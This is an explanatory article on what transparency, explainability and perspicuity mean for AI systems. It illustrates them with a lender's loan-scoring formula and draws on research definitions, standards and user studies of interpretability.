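# Transparency and explainability of AI systems: what outsiders can see and what they can understand

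## What are transparency, explainability and perspicuity?

Transparency and explainability are qualities that people ask of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially those that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place. Roughly, a system is transparent when outsiders can find out what it consists of, what data went into it and how its results are used. It is explainable when someone can make clear to a given audience how and why it produces those results. Many people use the two words interchangeably. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), a paper on what information people need about AI systems, attributes "considerable confusion" over what AI systems must provide, and to whom, to such partly overlapping terms. Perspicuity is a rarer and broader term that covers both qualities and several related ones.

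### A lender's scoring rule

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with this formula:

points = 20 + 4 × years in job + 3 × income in units of €10,000 − 15 × missed payments

The lender's software recommends refusal for every score below 40. An applicant with 2 years in her job, an income of €30,000 and 1 missed payment gets 20 + 8 + 9 − 15 = 22 points, so it recommends refusing her.

The formula is a *model*, a procedure that turns inputs (the facts about the applicant) into an *output* (the score of 22). Its *parameters* are the fixed numbers 20, 4, 3 and 15. An expert could have chosen them by hand, but in machine learning a program calculates them from *training data*, which for a lender would be records of earlier borrowers and whether they repaid. The *decision procedure* is the whole path from application to answer, including who enters the data, the threshold of 40, whether a loan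 officer may overrule the recommendation, and who hears complaints. The same formula can be used in a procedure where an officer reads every file or in one where the refusal letter goes out automatically.

Four parameters fit on one line. A neural network, the type of model behind image recognition and chatbots, has the same kinds of parts but can have millions of parameters or more. A single parameter seldom represents anything as familiar as a year in a job.

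### Baum's distinction

Baum and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Kevin Baum*, a published conference interview, distinguishes explainability from transparency. Kevin Baum, a philosopher and computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, told his interviewer Barbara Steffen that explainability researchers generally work on methods to explain how and why an otherwise opaque system arrives at its decisions. He treats transparency as a different property, which concerns making things such as "the system's formal properties", its training data and its role in a decision procedure available to a third party.

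The lender would be transparent in this sense if it published the formula, described the borrower records used to develop it and stated what happens to people who score below 40. It would explain the applicant's score if it told her that her missed payment took off 15 points and that her two years in the job added only 8. With a model this small, she could almost work out the explanation from the published formula, which may be one reason people treat the two words as synonyms.

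Baum's definitions take up one short paragraph among several "takes" on AI, trust and human capabilities, and he does not develop them into a theory. He reports how researchers use "explainability" more than he defines it, and the words "such as" leave the list of things to disclose open. He does not say what a formal property is or who counts as a third party, so anyone who builds on his remark has to define both. The remark was deliberate, though, since Baum also describes transparency and explainability on his own website as "perspicuity attributes" of AI.

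He has not always drawn the line in the same place. Speaking to Germany's freedom-of-information commissioners, Baum (2019), in *Weshalb wir KI verstehen können müssen* ("Why we must be able to understand AI"), counted at least three meanings of "transparency":

- People know that a system is judging them, on the basis of which data, and what happens to those data.
- Someone has a rough understanding of the system, can test it and can describe it formally.
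- Experts and affected people can follow an individual judgement, including the reasons behind it and their weights.

The last of these amounts to explanation, so the interview uses "transparency" more narrowly than the talk did. The narrower use has a practical advantage. In the talk, Baum said that the first kind of transparency was at most a regulatory challenge, while the third could be anything from very demanding to impossible for machine-learning systems. A rule that requires "transparency" without specifying which kind might therefore require a short notice or something nobody can deliver.

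In his interview, Baum also distinguishes explaining an output from finding out whether it is correct or appropriate. The latter is a question of justification, although explainability can often help with it. The arithmetic above explains the score of 22 completely, but it does not show that applicants with 22 points default more often than applicants with 45, that 15 points is a reasonable deduction for one missed payment, or even that the payment was missed. The applicant can use the explanation to check the entry for the missed payment, and dispute it if the lender has confused her with someone else. Correcting it would raise her score only to 37, however, and the software would still recommend refusal.

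### Where "perspicuity" comes from

In ordinary English "perspicuous" means clear or easy to follow. The technical use developed around Holger Hermanns, a computer scientist at Saarland University who works on verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification. *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns* (Hermanns and Steffen, 2025) dates his work on the subject to around 2016. In a keynote at ETAPS (2019), a European software conference, Hermanns called for a science of perspicuous computing. He complained that today's systems calculate outcomes and pass them on but have no built-in way to make their behaviour explicit. In the same year the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC) began work on the problem with German public research funding. Its researchers study perspicuity during a system's design, while it runs, and when someone inspects it after a malfunction.

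Hermanns's prime example is the diesel emissions scandal, which did not involve AI. A manufacturer built functions into its cars' software that worked against the interests of owners and the public. The software was so complex that its workings stayed hidden, and about seven years after the discovery, courts were still hearing cases that depended partly on deciphering it. Hermanns would like people to have a right to inspect the software in things they own, even an electric bike's battery charger, which could, for all the owner knows, start charging less well once the warranty runs out.

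*Towards Perspicuity Requirements*, by Sterz, Baum, Lauber-Rönsberg and Hermanns (2021), turned the word "perspicuity" into a category. The paper belongs to requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that determines what a system must do and how well. It groups explainability, transparency, traceability, explicability, interpretability, understandability "and the like" under perspicuity. Sterz and colleagues argue that these form a meaningful and distinct class of quality attributes, from which new requirements and challenges arise. They also argue that perspicuity is needed as a requirement for legal, societal and moral reasons, and for consistency within requirements engineering.

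If engineers accepted perspicuity as a requirement, a lender ordering scoring software would have to specify who must be able to see or understand what, just as it already specifies how fast and secure the software must be. It could then send back software that fell short. However, the five-page vision paper argues for this category without measuring anything. Grouping six qualities under one heading also doesn't mean that a system with one of them will have the others. For example, a lender can publish a formula that no applicant understands.

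In a later CPEC project on human oversight, researchers from the same circle expect perspicuity to make important properties of a system verifiable. They warn that opacity can keep investigators from finding the cause of a failure and so from holding the right people accountable. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person needs four things to oversee a system effectively: the power to change something, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Explainability and transparency measures arguably help with the knowledge, but a loan officer who understands exactly why the applicant scored 22 may still lack the authority to overrule the recommendation.

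### Why a system is a black box

Engineers call a system a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot see or follow what happens in between. *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for this. Some systems are proprietary, and their owners fear losing a competitive advantage if they let others look inside. Other systems, such as neural networks, represent information in a form that even their developers cannot understand. The paper leaves secrecy to "policy and regulatory experts" and deals only with the second problem, arguing that a person who decides on a system's recommendation often needs the reasons behind it.

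If the lender kept its formula secret, the applicant would see only the refusal. The problem would be a lack of transparency, and publishing the formula would quickly solve it. If the lender replaced the formula with a large neural network and published every parameter, anyone could inspect the system, but nobody could understand how it reached its decisions. The system would then need to be made explainable, and further disclosure would do little to achieve that.

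Jenna Burrell pointed out another obstacle in 2016. Most people lack the technical literacy to read code or models, even those that a specialist finds easy. The diesel case shows that this can be true of public authorities as well. According to Hermanns and Steffen, the experts at the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the German agency responsible for investigating the car industry, could measure exhaust emissions but knew little about analysing software. Giving them the source code would therefore not have been enough.

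Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, extend the list to eight sources and propose first remedies for each.

| Group | Source of opacity | What stands in the way | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | Too many parts, or parts that interact in tangled ways | Simpler models, better programming practice, simplifying explanations |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | The system encodes information in patterns unlike human concepts | Mapping the patterns to human concepts, coining new concepts, models that avoid such patterns from the start |
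| Analytical | Missing skills and background knowledge | The reader lacks the training | Education, explanations for the particular audience, deferring to experts |
| Analytical | Missing tools | Nobody has built the necessary tool, or it is unavailable | Developing tools for explanation and visualisation |
| Analytical | Lacking resources | The analysis takes too much computing power, time or money | More resources, or a less demanding model or method |
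| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | No one person can check what every colleague or supplier contributed | Collaboration, trustworthy expert institutions |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | The people who understood an old program have gone | Reverse engineering, replacement, documentation |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | The owner hides the workings | Reverse engineering, law, open-source software, whistle-blowing |

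The table suggests that pairing secrecy with transparency, and incomprehensibility with explainability, is rough but not wrong. Some remedies involve neither transparency nor explainability. For example, a bank that still runs programs in COBOL, a 1950s language whose last generation of specialists is retiring, needs documentation and trainees. Outsiders can also get past secrecy without the owner's cooperation. Mann and colleagues cite attempts to reverse-engineer the credit scores of the German company SCHUFA. And an owner can appear to disclose something while hiding it, by burying relevant facts under a mass of irrelevant ones. In practice, the paper suggests asking first whether someone is concealing the system, and then whether the relevant experts can understand it. If they can, the problem is probably that the layperson lacks skills, knowledge or tools. If they cannot, one has to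 look for causes such as complexity or foreign representation.

Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither users nor engineers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can follow in real time the steps that lead to an output, and doubts that they could always do so afterwards. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to what an observer knows, or could know given the observer's nature. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further, claiming that every system that uses neural networks is opaque both in practice and in principle, and lacks explainability. The claim about opacity is easier to accept than the one about explainability. A partial explanation of what a network does may be possible even if nobody can follow it step by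 step, and several of the tools that Mann and colleagues list are meant to provide one, such as maps that highlight the regions of an image that decided its classification.

### Who counts as a third party

Baum defines transparency in terms of a third party but does not define that term. It most naturally means anyone outside the organisations that build or run the system. For the lender, that includes the applicant, a consumer group, an outside auditor, a regulator, a court, a researcher and a journalist. It excludes the loan officer, who works for the organisation that runs the system. It also excludes a lender that bought its scoring software from a supplier, even if the supplier discloses no more to that lender than to the applicant.

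These people do not all want to know the same things. In his 2019 talk, Baum described four perspectives. In the lender's case, the developer and the expert who works with the system are inside the organisation, and the other two groups are outside it. An affected person wants to understand a decision, spot mistakes in it and contest it, with professional help if necessary. Watchdogs and regulators want to know whether the system disadvantages particular groups, and whether the explanations supplied with it match what happens inside it. *Transparency as Answerability* generalises this with the idea of a role, a type of stakeholder with a particular need for information. The paper also treats the recipient's ability to understand the information as part of transparency. Baum's remark requires only that the information be available, so by his standard the lender has disclosed its formula even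 to an applicant who cannot read it.

For the most advanced AI models, the third parties include two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that all third-party access is still at the developer's discretion. Many independent organisations use the same public interface as paying customers or get brief access to a model before its release, rarely starting more than a few weeks ahead. Some companies do not usually name their evaluators. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions third-party assessment without saying who carried it out.

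## How does disclosing a system differ from explaining it?

Disclosure succeeds once an outsider can get the information about a system, whereas an explanation has to help someone understand the system and can fail even if it is accurate and easy to find. Researchers in requirements engineering have defined in some detail what makes a system explainable. Baum's notion of transparency has no equally detailed definition, but we can build one on the same pattern and compare the two.

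### What makes a system explainable

*Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) defines a system S as explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A in a context C, if and only if some explainer E can give A information I that enables A to understand X in C.

| Element | What it stands for | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| System (S) | The system in question | The scoring software |
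| Aspect (X) | What someone wants to understand about it | Why this applicant scored 22 |
| Addressee (A) | The person who is to understand | The applicant |
| Context (C) | The situation in which the explanation arrives | She is reading a refusal letter and has two weeks to appeal |
| Explainer (E) | Whoever or whatever supplies the information | The program that writes the letter, or a loan officer |
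| Information (I) | The explanation itself | The missed payment took off 15 points and two years in the job added 8 |
| Understanding | The result that counts as success | She can tell which facts lowered her score, and by how much |

Chazette and colleagues reviewed 229 papers from several disciplines and discussed the competing definitions of explainability with six philosophers and psychologists. They concluded that explainability has several complementary definitions rather than a single one, because writers differ over what needs explaining. Some want to understand a system's reasoning or its parameters. Others care about the criteria behind a decision, how accurate the system is, or what information it has about its user.

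Whether a system is explainable therefore depends on who needs the explanation, what they need to understand, and the context. The lender's software may be explainable to a risk analyst with a spreadsheet but not to an applicant on the phone. The applicant may be able to understand which facts lowered her score but not how the lender arrived at a deduction of 15 points. Chazette and colleagues mention time pressure, the stakes and the type of system as parts of the context. An explanation that works for someone with a free evening might fail in a two-minute call.

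The explainer is the least settled variable. The definition requires only "an entity", which could be a loan officer or a consumer group, but the commentary on it describes explainers as systems or parts of systems. On the wider reading, software that never explains itself is still explainable if an outside expert can explain it. A black box could also become explainable without any change to it, because somebody invented a better method of explanation.

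Chazette and colleagues built the definition around understanding partly because researchers can measure it, for example with questionnaires or usability tests. Another method is forward simulation, in which people try to predict what a system will do. In the user study *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants looked at plots of data over time and predicted whether the AI would put each one in class A or class B. A heatmap highlighted the stretch of each plot on which the AI supposedly relied. Participants saw the AI's answer after each guess during training but not during the test, so their test score showed what they had learned. The researchers also varied how much the heatmap overlapped with the stretch that distinguished the two classes, from 100% to 55%.

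The 2021 definition does not explicitly require an explanation to be correct. A letter could cite the applicant's missed payment when the decision had depended on her postcode, and she might accept it. One could reply that she would only believe she understood the decision. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, prefer to require correctness explicitly. They compared the 2021 definition with three others from software engineering and made further changes, including a stated goal for each explanation. They also allow one system to explain another, as when someone fails to get a coffee from a smart machine and later receives a notification about it from a smart-home app. And they ask less of a single explanation, which only has to contribute to understanding.

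### A matching definition of transparency

Baum never defined transparency with variables, but his remark suggests this reconstruction:

*A system is transparent to a party P about an item D if P can obtain D.*

P is a third party, and D is a piece of information about the system's formal properties, its training data or its role in a decision. Transparency in this sense is as relative as explainability. If the lender showed its borrower records only to a regulator but published its formula, it would be transparent to the regulator about the records and to everyone about the formula.

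Whether outsiders "can obtain" the formula depends on which version the lender publishes and how hard or expensive it is to get. If the lender publishes only last year's formula and now uses a different one, it is not transparent about the current one. Few people would call a formula available if they could inspect it only by appointment at one office. The reconstruction sets no limit on effort or cost, so a law or contract that relied on it would have to set one.

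The two definitions differ in what the outsider or addressee gets. A disclosed item, such as a list of parameters, exists whether or not anyone asks for it and can be the same for everybody. Someone has to fit an explanation to its addressee, which usually means leaving out most of the system. Baum's transparency concerns only outsiders, while the addressee of an explanation can also be a loan officer or a developer. The biggest difference is in what counts as success. One can check whether the lender is transparent about its formula by asking for it and seeing whether it arrives, but checking whether the software is explainable to applicants requires testing what they understand.

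A single act can both disclose and explain, since anyone who explains something also passes on information. Chazette and colleagues connect explainability with disclosing information and expect explanations to make a system more transparent. Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, likewise treat explanations as a way to achieve transparency, though their survey of 107 software users led them to warn that badly designed explanations can have the opposite effect. They use a wider sense of transparency, in which a person sees the inner mechanism. In Baum's narrower sense, an explanation makes a system transparent only about what the explanation contains. If the letter tells the applicant that a missed payment lowers the score by 15 points, the lender has disclosed one parameter but not the other three.

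### Available, received, understood

Two publications from the autumn of 2025 make a similar distinction. Both come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write international technical standards. According to ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), standard 12792, transparency means that stakeholders "receive relevant information about the system". ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), technical specification TS 6254, defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The committee acknowledges in the specification's introduction that the field's terminology is inconsistent and that people sometimes discuss methods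 of explanation under the heading of transparency.

The standard covers more than Baum does. Its stakeholders include customers and partners in a supply chain, so a lender that buys scoring software from a supplier counts as one. Its list of items includes models and datasets, much as Baum's does, but also unsuitable uses of the system, labour practices and environmental effects.

The choice of verb matters more than the length of the list. Baum requires that information be available, the transparency standard that stakeholders receive it, and the explainability specification that an audience comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. These are three different tests:

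- The lender puts its formula on a web page that no other page links to. The formula is available, but no applicant has received it.
- The lender prints the formula in every refusal letter. Applicants have now received it, and many may skip it.
- An applicant reads the formula and works out that she would have scored 37 without the missed payment. She has understood how it applies to her.

The ISO/IEC standard does not strictly distinguish between receiving information and having access to it. Right after defining transparency, it describes it as giving stakeholders "access to information, so they can better understand" how a system is developed and used. Here, understanding is the purpose of transparency, not part of its definition.

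Anyone who drafts a rule has to choose whether information must be available, received or understood. A lender can make information available without any applicant hearing of it. If applicants must receive it, the lender has to work out who needs it and send it to them. If they must understand it, nobody can tell whether the lender has complied without testing some of them.

### Can a system have one without the other?

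A lender that replaces its formula with a neural network and publishes all billion parameters is transparent about those parameters, but perhaps nobody can explain how the network reaches its decisions. The published parameters may still help outsiders explain other aspects of the system. A consumer group could download the network, run it on invented applications to see which ones it refuses, and tell an applicant that a slightly higher income would have changed her result.

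*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers an examiner who has a system's decision function, source code and training data, and wants to check the owner's explanations. The examiner can verify that the owner used the explanation software properly, which rules out manipulation. But the examiner could also generate other explanations of the same decision, and the paper argues that there is in general no notion of a "correct" explanation to check them against. If this is right, disclosure can catch an owner who cheats, but cannot by itself show which explanation to believe.

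Conversely, the lender could keep its model secret but tell the applicant in the refusal letter that the software would not have recommended refusal if she had missed no payments and had an income of €40,000. Under the original formula, she would then have scored 20 + 8 + 12 = 40, just enough. She now understands something useful about her own case, but she still does not know the formula, the data behind it or whether a person read her file, and she has to trust that the letter is accurate.

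The lender cannot explain a decision to an outsider without disclosing something, since even the letter discloses some information. But it could explain every score to its own loan officers and tell outsiders nothing, which would make the software explainable to the officers but not transparent to anyone.

Small disclosures can also add up. An application lies exactly on the threshold of 40 points when

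4 × years in job + 3 × income in units of €10,000 − 15 × missed payments = 20

Every letter that names a case on this threshold gives the reader one equation. A journalist who knew that the model only adds up these three weighted inputs could use three sufficiently different letters to calculate which applications the software refuses, though not how many points each fact is worth. Real models are rarely so easy to reconstruct, but owners have some reason to worry that explanations will expose their models. Chazette and colleagues list trade secrets among the things that explainability can harm.

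With the original short formula, disclosing the system is almost the same as explaining it, which is probably one reason people confuse the two. But the applicant also has to know what the lender entered for her, and she will need help if she struggles with arithmetic.

Even rules that people can read may not help them understand a system. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by asking a series of if-then questions. Suppose a lender's past decisions follow the simple principle of refusing anyone whose debts exceed their income. A tree that can compare only one number at a time with a fixed value cannot express this principle directly, so it has to approximate it with many small rules. One might refuse people who earn less than €30,000 and owe more than €30,000, another might do the same at €31,000, and so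 on. An outsider could trace any decision through these rules without noticing the principle. The paper rates such a tree as no more informative to a human than the weights of a neural network.

### What happens when people see a model's workings

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a formula helps the people who use it. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them to estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Two groups saw a model's formula, which had either two inputs or eight. Two more groups saw only the predictions of a two-input or an eight-input model, and a fifth group had no model. The two-input formula was:

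price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers picked ten ordinary apartments for which the two models made the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so that only the presentation of the model differed between groups. After some practice, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

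| What participants saw | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average gap between their own estimate and the model's prediction | Average error in their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with two inputs | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Formula with eight inputs | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Predictions only, two inputs | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Predictions only, eight inputs | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
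| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula predicted the model's output with about a third less error than people who saw only the two-input model's predictions. Those shown the long formula guessed worse than any other group. On the test of forward simulation, disclosing the formula therefore produced understanding only when the formula was short.

Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected participants to follow the short, visible formula more closely than the hidden model with eight inputs, but found no significant difference. All four groups with a model estimated prices much better than the group without one, but on average they would have done better still if they had copied the model's estimates.

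The researchers also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. They made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The short formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it gives a price of 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. Participants who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not, even though they could see how much it added for each bathroom. The average estimates of the four groups ranged from about $1.25 million to $1.48 million.

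The short formula predicted a price of $1.19 million for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The four groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction, but the estimates of those who saw a formula were further from the sale price.

Three more experiments, with 2,550 new participants, tested these findings further. One cut the apartment prices to a tenth, close to typical American prices, and got much the same results, so New York's high prices did not explain them. In another, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they heard anything about a model. This time those who saw a formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the last experiment, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again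 made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but with the warning the difference disappeared or was too small to be significant.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload makes people who are busy with coefficients overlook an unusual apartment. They had also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People who could predict the model well would have had its inflated price in mind before they gave their own. But the formula still did harm in the last experiment, where people didn't have to guess the model's prediction, so this kind of anchoring cannot fully explain the harm. The effect of the warning and the poor results with the eight-input formula both fit overload well.

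In terms of the 2021 definition, the short formula helped people understand one aspect of the model, what it would predict, but didn't help them see when it would go wrong. Someone who wants explanations to prevent mistakes should therefore measure how many mistakes people catch, not just whether they can predict the model. The review by Chazette and colleagues lists similar dangers of explanations, which can overwhelm users with information and lead them to agree with incorrect suggestions.

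The experiments tested laypeople, who worked for a small fee, on one task with one kind of model, and the researchers expect that results might differ for experts or in other domains. The experiments also put participants in the position of a loan officer who uses a model to reach a judgement, rather than an applicant who wants to contest one or a regulator who can spend a week studying a formula.

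In a later experiment, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. About half of them saw curves showing how much each of six inputs, such as temperature or time of day, added to the model's prediction. These people made slightly smaller errors than the others and were slightly more willing to rely on the model, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect of transparency. Letting people adjust the model's predictions did make them significantly more willing to use it. As in the apartment experiments, people who saw a model's workings did not necessarily follow it more, although nobody in this experiment had to predict the model's output or catch a planted mistake.

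The complaint about overload came up again in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations in Text-to-SQL* (2024), which studied software that translates plain-language questions into database queries. Participants who got the most detailed explanations of how the software produced a query called them long and complicated. The explanations helped with hard questions but not with extra-hard ones, where people presumably needed help most.

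### Is information that nobody understands still transparency?

Many people would object to calling the lender with a billion published parameters transparent. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), associates transparency with some understanding of the mechanism by which a model works. *Transparency as Answerability* also counts the recipient's ability to understand as part of transparency. On these views, the lender is as opaque as it was before publishing. There is also a practical problem with counting only access, which is that a company could release everything it has and take credit for its openness without helping applicants understand anything more.

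The best reply is that "nobody" usually means nobody among the people the speaker has in mind. The apartment experiments illustrate this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartments by looking at the formula, which plainly overvalued extra bathrooms. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. So experts had used the formula to see where to look for a mistake, even though it did not help lay participants notice the mistake. An applicant who can't read a model may still benefit if a consumer group or a regulator can read it.

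A file of parameters that nobody can understand today may make more sense once researchers have better tools, provided that somebody has kept a copy. The courts that dealt with the diesel scandal could not have examined the software years later if the code had disappeared.

Making understanding a condition of transparency would also give a company an excuse not to release its model, since it could argue that people would not understand the model and so would be no better informed. If the two are kept separate, critics can demand both the model and an explanation, and object if they don't get either one.

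The reply depends on somebody examining what the company has released. It is also of little use to an applicant who has two weeks to appeal. She may be better off with the lender that keeps its model secret but sends a helpful letter, as long as the letter is true. Access alone is therefore a weak standard, and a demand for transparency is more useful if it names the item to be disclosed and the reader who needs it. ISO/IEC's definition partly does this by using the word "relevant", since a billion numbers are relevant to a researcher equipped to study them but rarely to someone who has just been refused a loan.

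## How do interpretability, traceability and related terms fit in?

Researchers use many related terms alongside transparency and explainability. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists 17 common ones that researchers often leave undefined. It also identifies circular definitions, such as one that calls something explainable "when we can interpret it". Brent Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* more usefully sorts terms by the question each one answers. The table below does the same for five terms, using the lender's original formula.

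| Term | Question | What the lender could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How does the model work, and how did it produce this output? | Each missed payment takes off 15 points, whoever applies |
| Understandability | Can a person grasp what the model does without studying its internal structure? | People with steady jobs, good incomes and no missed payments score higher |
| Comprehensibility | Does the model represent what it has learned in a form that people can read? | A formula with four numbers and three named inputs |
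| Traceability | Which records would let someone investigate the decision later? | A log entry with the version of the formula, the three facts entered and the score of 22 |
| Explicability | How does the system work, and who is responsible for the way it works? | The formula, and the name of the manager who approved it |

Mittelstadt calls a model fully interpretable if a human can understand the full set of causes of an output. He also mentions a definition that requires a well-informed person to be able to consistently predict what the model will do. A model can meet one definition and fail the other. For example, a loan officer who has seen thousands of a model's scores may predict new ones well without knowing the formula.

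The definitions of understandability and comprehensibility come from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a review of about 400 publications. It defines interpretability as the ability to explain something, or give its meaning, in terms a human understands. This definition is hard to tell apart from the other two.

Explicability is an umbrella term. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (2025), Hyundeuk Cheon attributes it to the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues, who combined intelligibility (how does it work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). Nobody can establish responsibility by studying the model. Sterz and colleagues nevertheless list explicability under perspicuity, which is also an umbrella term.

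Traceability differs from the other terms because it depends on records that someone has to keep while the system is running. Mittelstadt points out that nobody can compute an explanation after the event without the right data. Suppose the lender publishes its current formula but deletes old versions and doesn't store the facts it entered. Someone who was refused last spring could read today's formula and still not find out how she got her score. If a lender keeps perfect logs but shows them to nobody, its system is traceable but not transparent to outsiders.

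### What auditors and applicants need

Auditability and contestability describe what people can do with this information. A system is auditable if an examiner can check it against a standard, such as a rule against discrimination. A decision is contestable if the person it affects can challenge it and get it changed.

Mittelstadt regards traceability as a basic requirement for auditing a system's past behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds in *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, that explainable systems are easier to audit thoroughly and that people often need transparency to get redress for a wrong output. An auditor of the lender would want the logs for a sample of applications and the formula in force at the time. To check whether the formula disadvantages women, the auditor would also need to know which applicants were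 women, which the formula does not use and the lender may never have recorded.

Lipton argues that for an explanation to help someone contest a decision, it must reason clearly from claims that could be proved false, and there must be a natural way to challenge those claims and correct the decision. A loan applicant who is told "You missed a payment in May" can check that claim against her bank statement and dispute it if it is wrong, but "Your profile does not match our lending criteria" gives her nothing to disprove. Even the first explanation won't help her if nobody at the lender will read the statement and recalculate her score, so contestability also requires a review procedure, which no model can supply.

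### Transparency as a model that people can follow

Much of the confusion over "transparency" comes from a use quite unlike Baum's. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a transparent model is one whose mechanism a person can understand, whoever has access to it. The lender's formula would be transparent in this sense even if the lender locked it in a safe. Lipton distinguishes three levels:

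- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The applicant's score takes a minute with a pencil.
- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, such as "15 points off for each missed payment". An input called "customer index 7", bought from a data broker, would fail.
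- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm that sets the parameters. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs as the lender's does, one can prove that training arrives at a single solution. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, offers no such guarantee.

Linear models do not automatically pass these tests. One with thousands of inputs is too big for a person to simulate, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. Even an intuitive parameter can mislead, since vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immune systems. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, so a lender that replaced its formula with a loan officer's judgement would become less transparent in this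 sense.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopted Lipton's three levels and defined a transparent model as one that is understandable "by itself". They call transparency a passive characteristic of a model and explainability an active one, which covers whatever a model does to clarify how it works. They also nest the levels, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. This nesting doesn't fit Lipton's definitions, because a formula with three anonymous inputs is simulatable (it is easy to calculate by hand) but not decomposable (nobody can say what its parts mean). Lipton also describes a frequent trade-off between two of the levels. A linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to perform as well as a neural network, and so loses decomposability while remaining algorithmically transparent.

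### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel discusses scientists who cannot follow their own software. She leaves out secrecy and lay readers' lack of training, and distinguishes three things a skilled user might know. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used.

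Suppose the applicant earned €39,000. The formula gives her 3 × 3.9 = 11.7 points for income. If the software rounded incomes down to whole units of €10,000, she would get only 9. Someone who knew the formula but not the code would miss this, and even someone who knew both might not know that a credit agency had sent the lender another customer's payment record that day.

Creel gives real examples of such errors. Scientists working on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomical project, ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, which reading the code would not reveal.

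Creel argues that a system can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others. In a small neural network, an engineer may be able to trace how every artificial neuron responds to an image, yet not know why the network classifies the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Such a network lacks functional transparency. For the same reason, she finds Lipton's simulatability too weak if it requires only that someone can trace one input to its output. A person could trace an input that leads straight to an error message and understand nothing else about the program.

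### Transparency as information, raw material or purpose

NIST's use is closer to Baum's. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know that they are doing so. The information ranges from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system. NIST then assigns a question to each of three terms:

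- Transparency can answer "what happened". The software gave the applicant 22 points and recommended refusal.
- Explainability can answer "how". The software added points for her job and income and subtracted points for a missed payment.
- Interpretability can answer "why", and what the decision means to the user. The lender treats a score below 40 as a sign that she might not repay.

Baum uses "explainability" to cover both "how" and "why". Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for how a model works, and reserves "transparency" for how institutions design, test and govern it. Lipton, by contrast, uses "transparency" only for how the model works.

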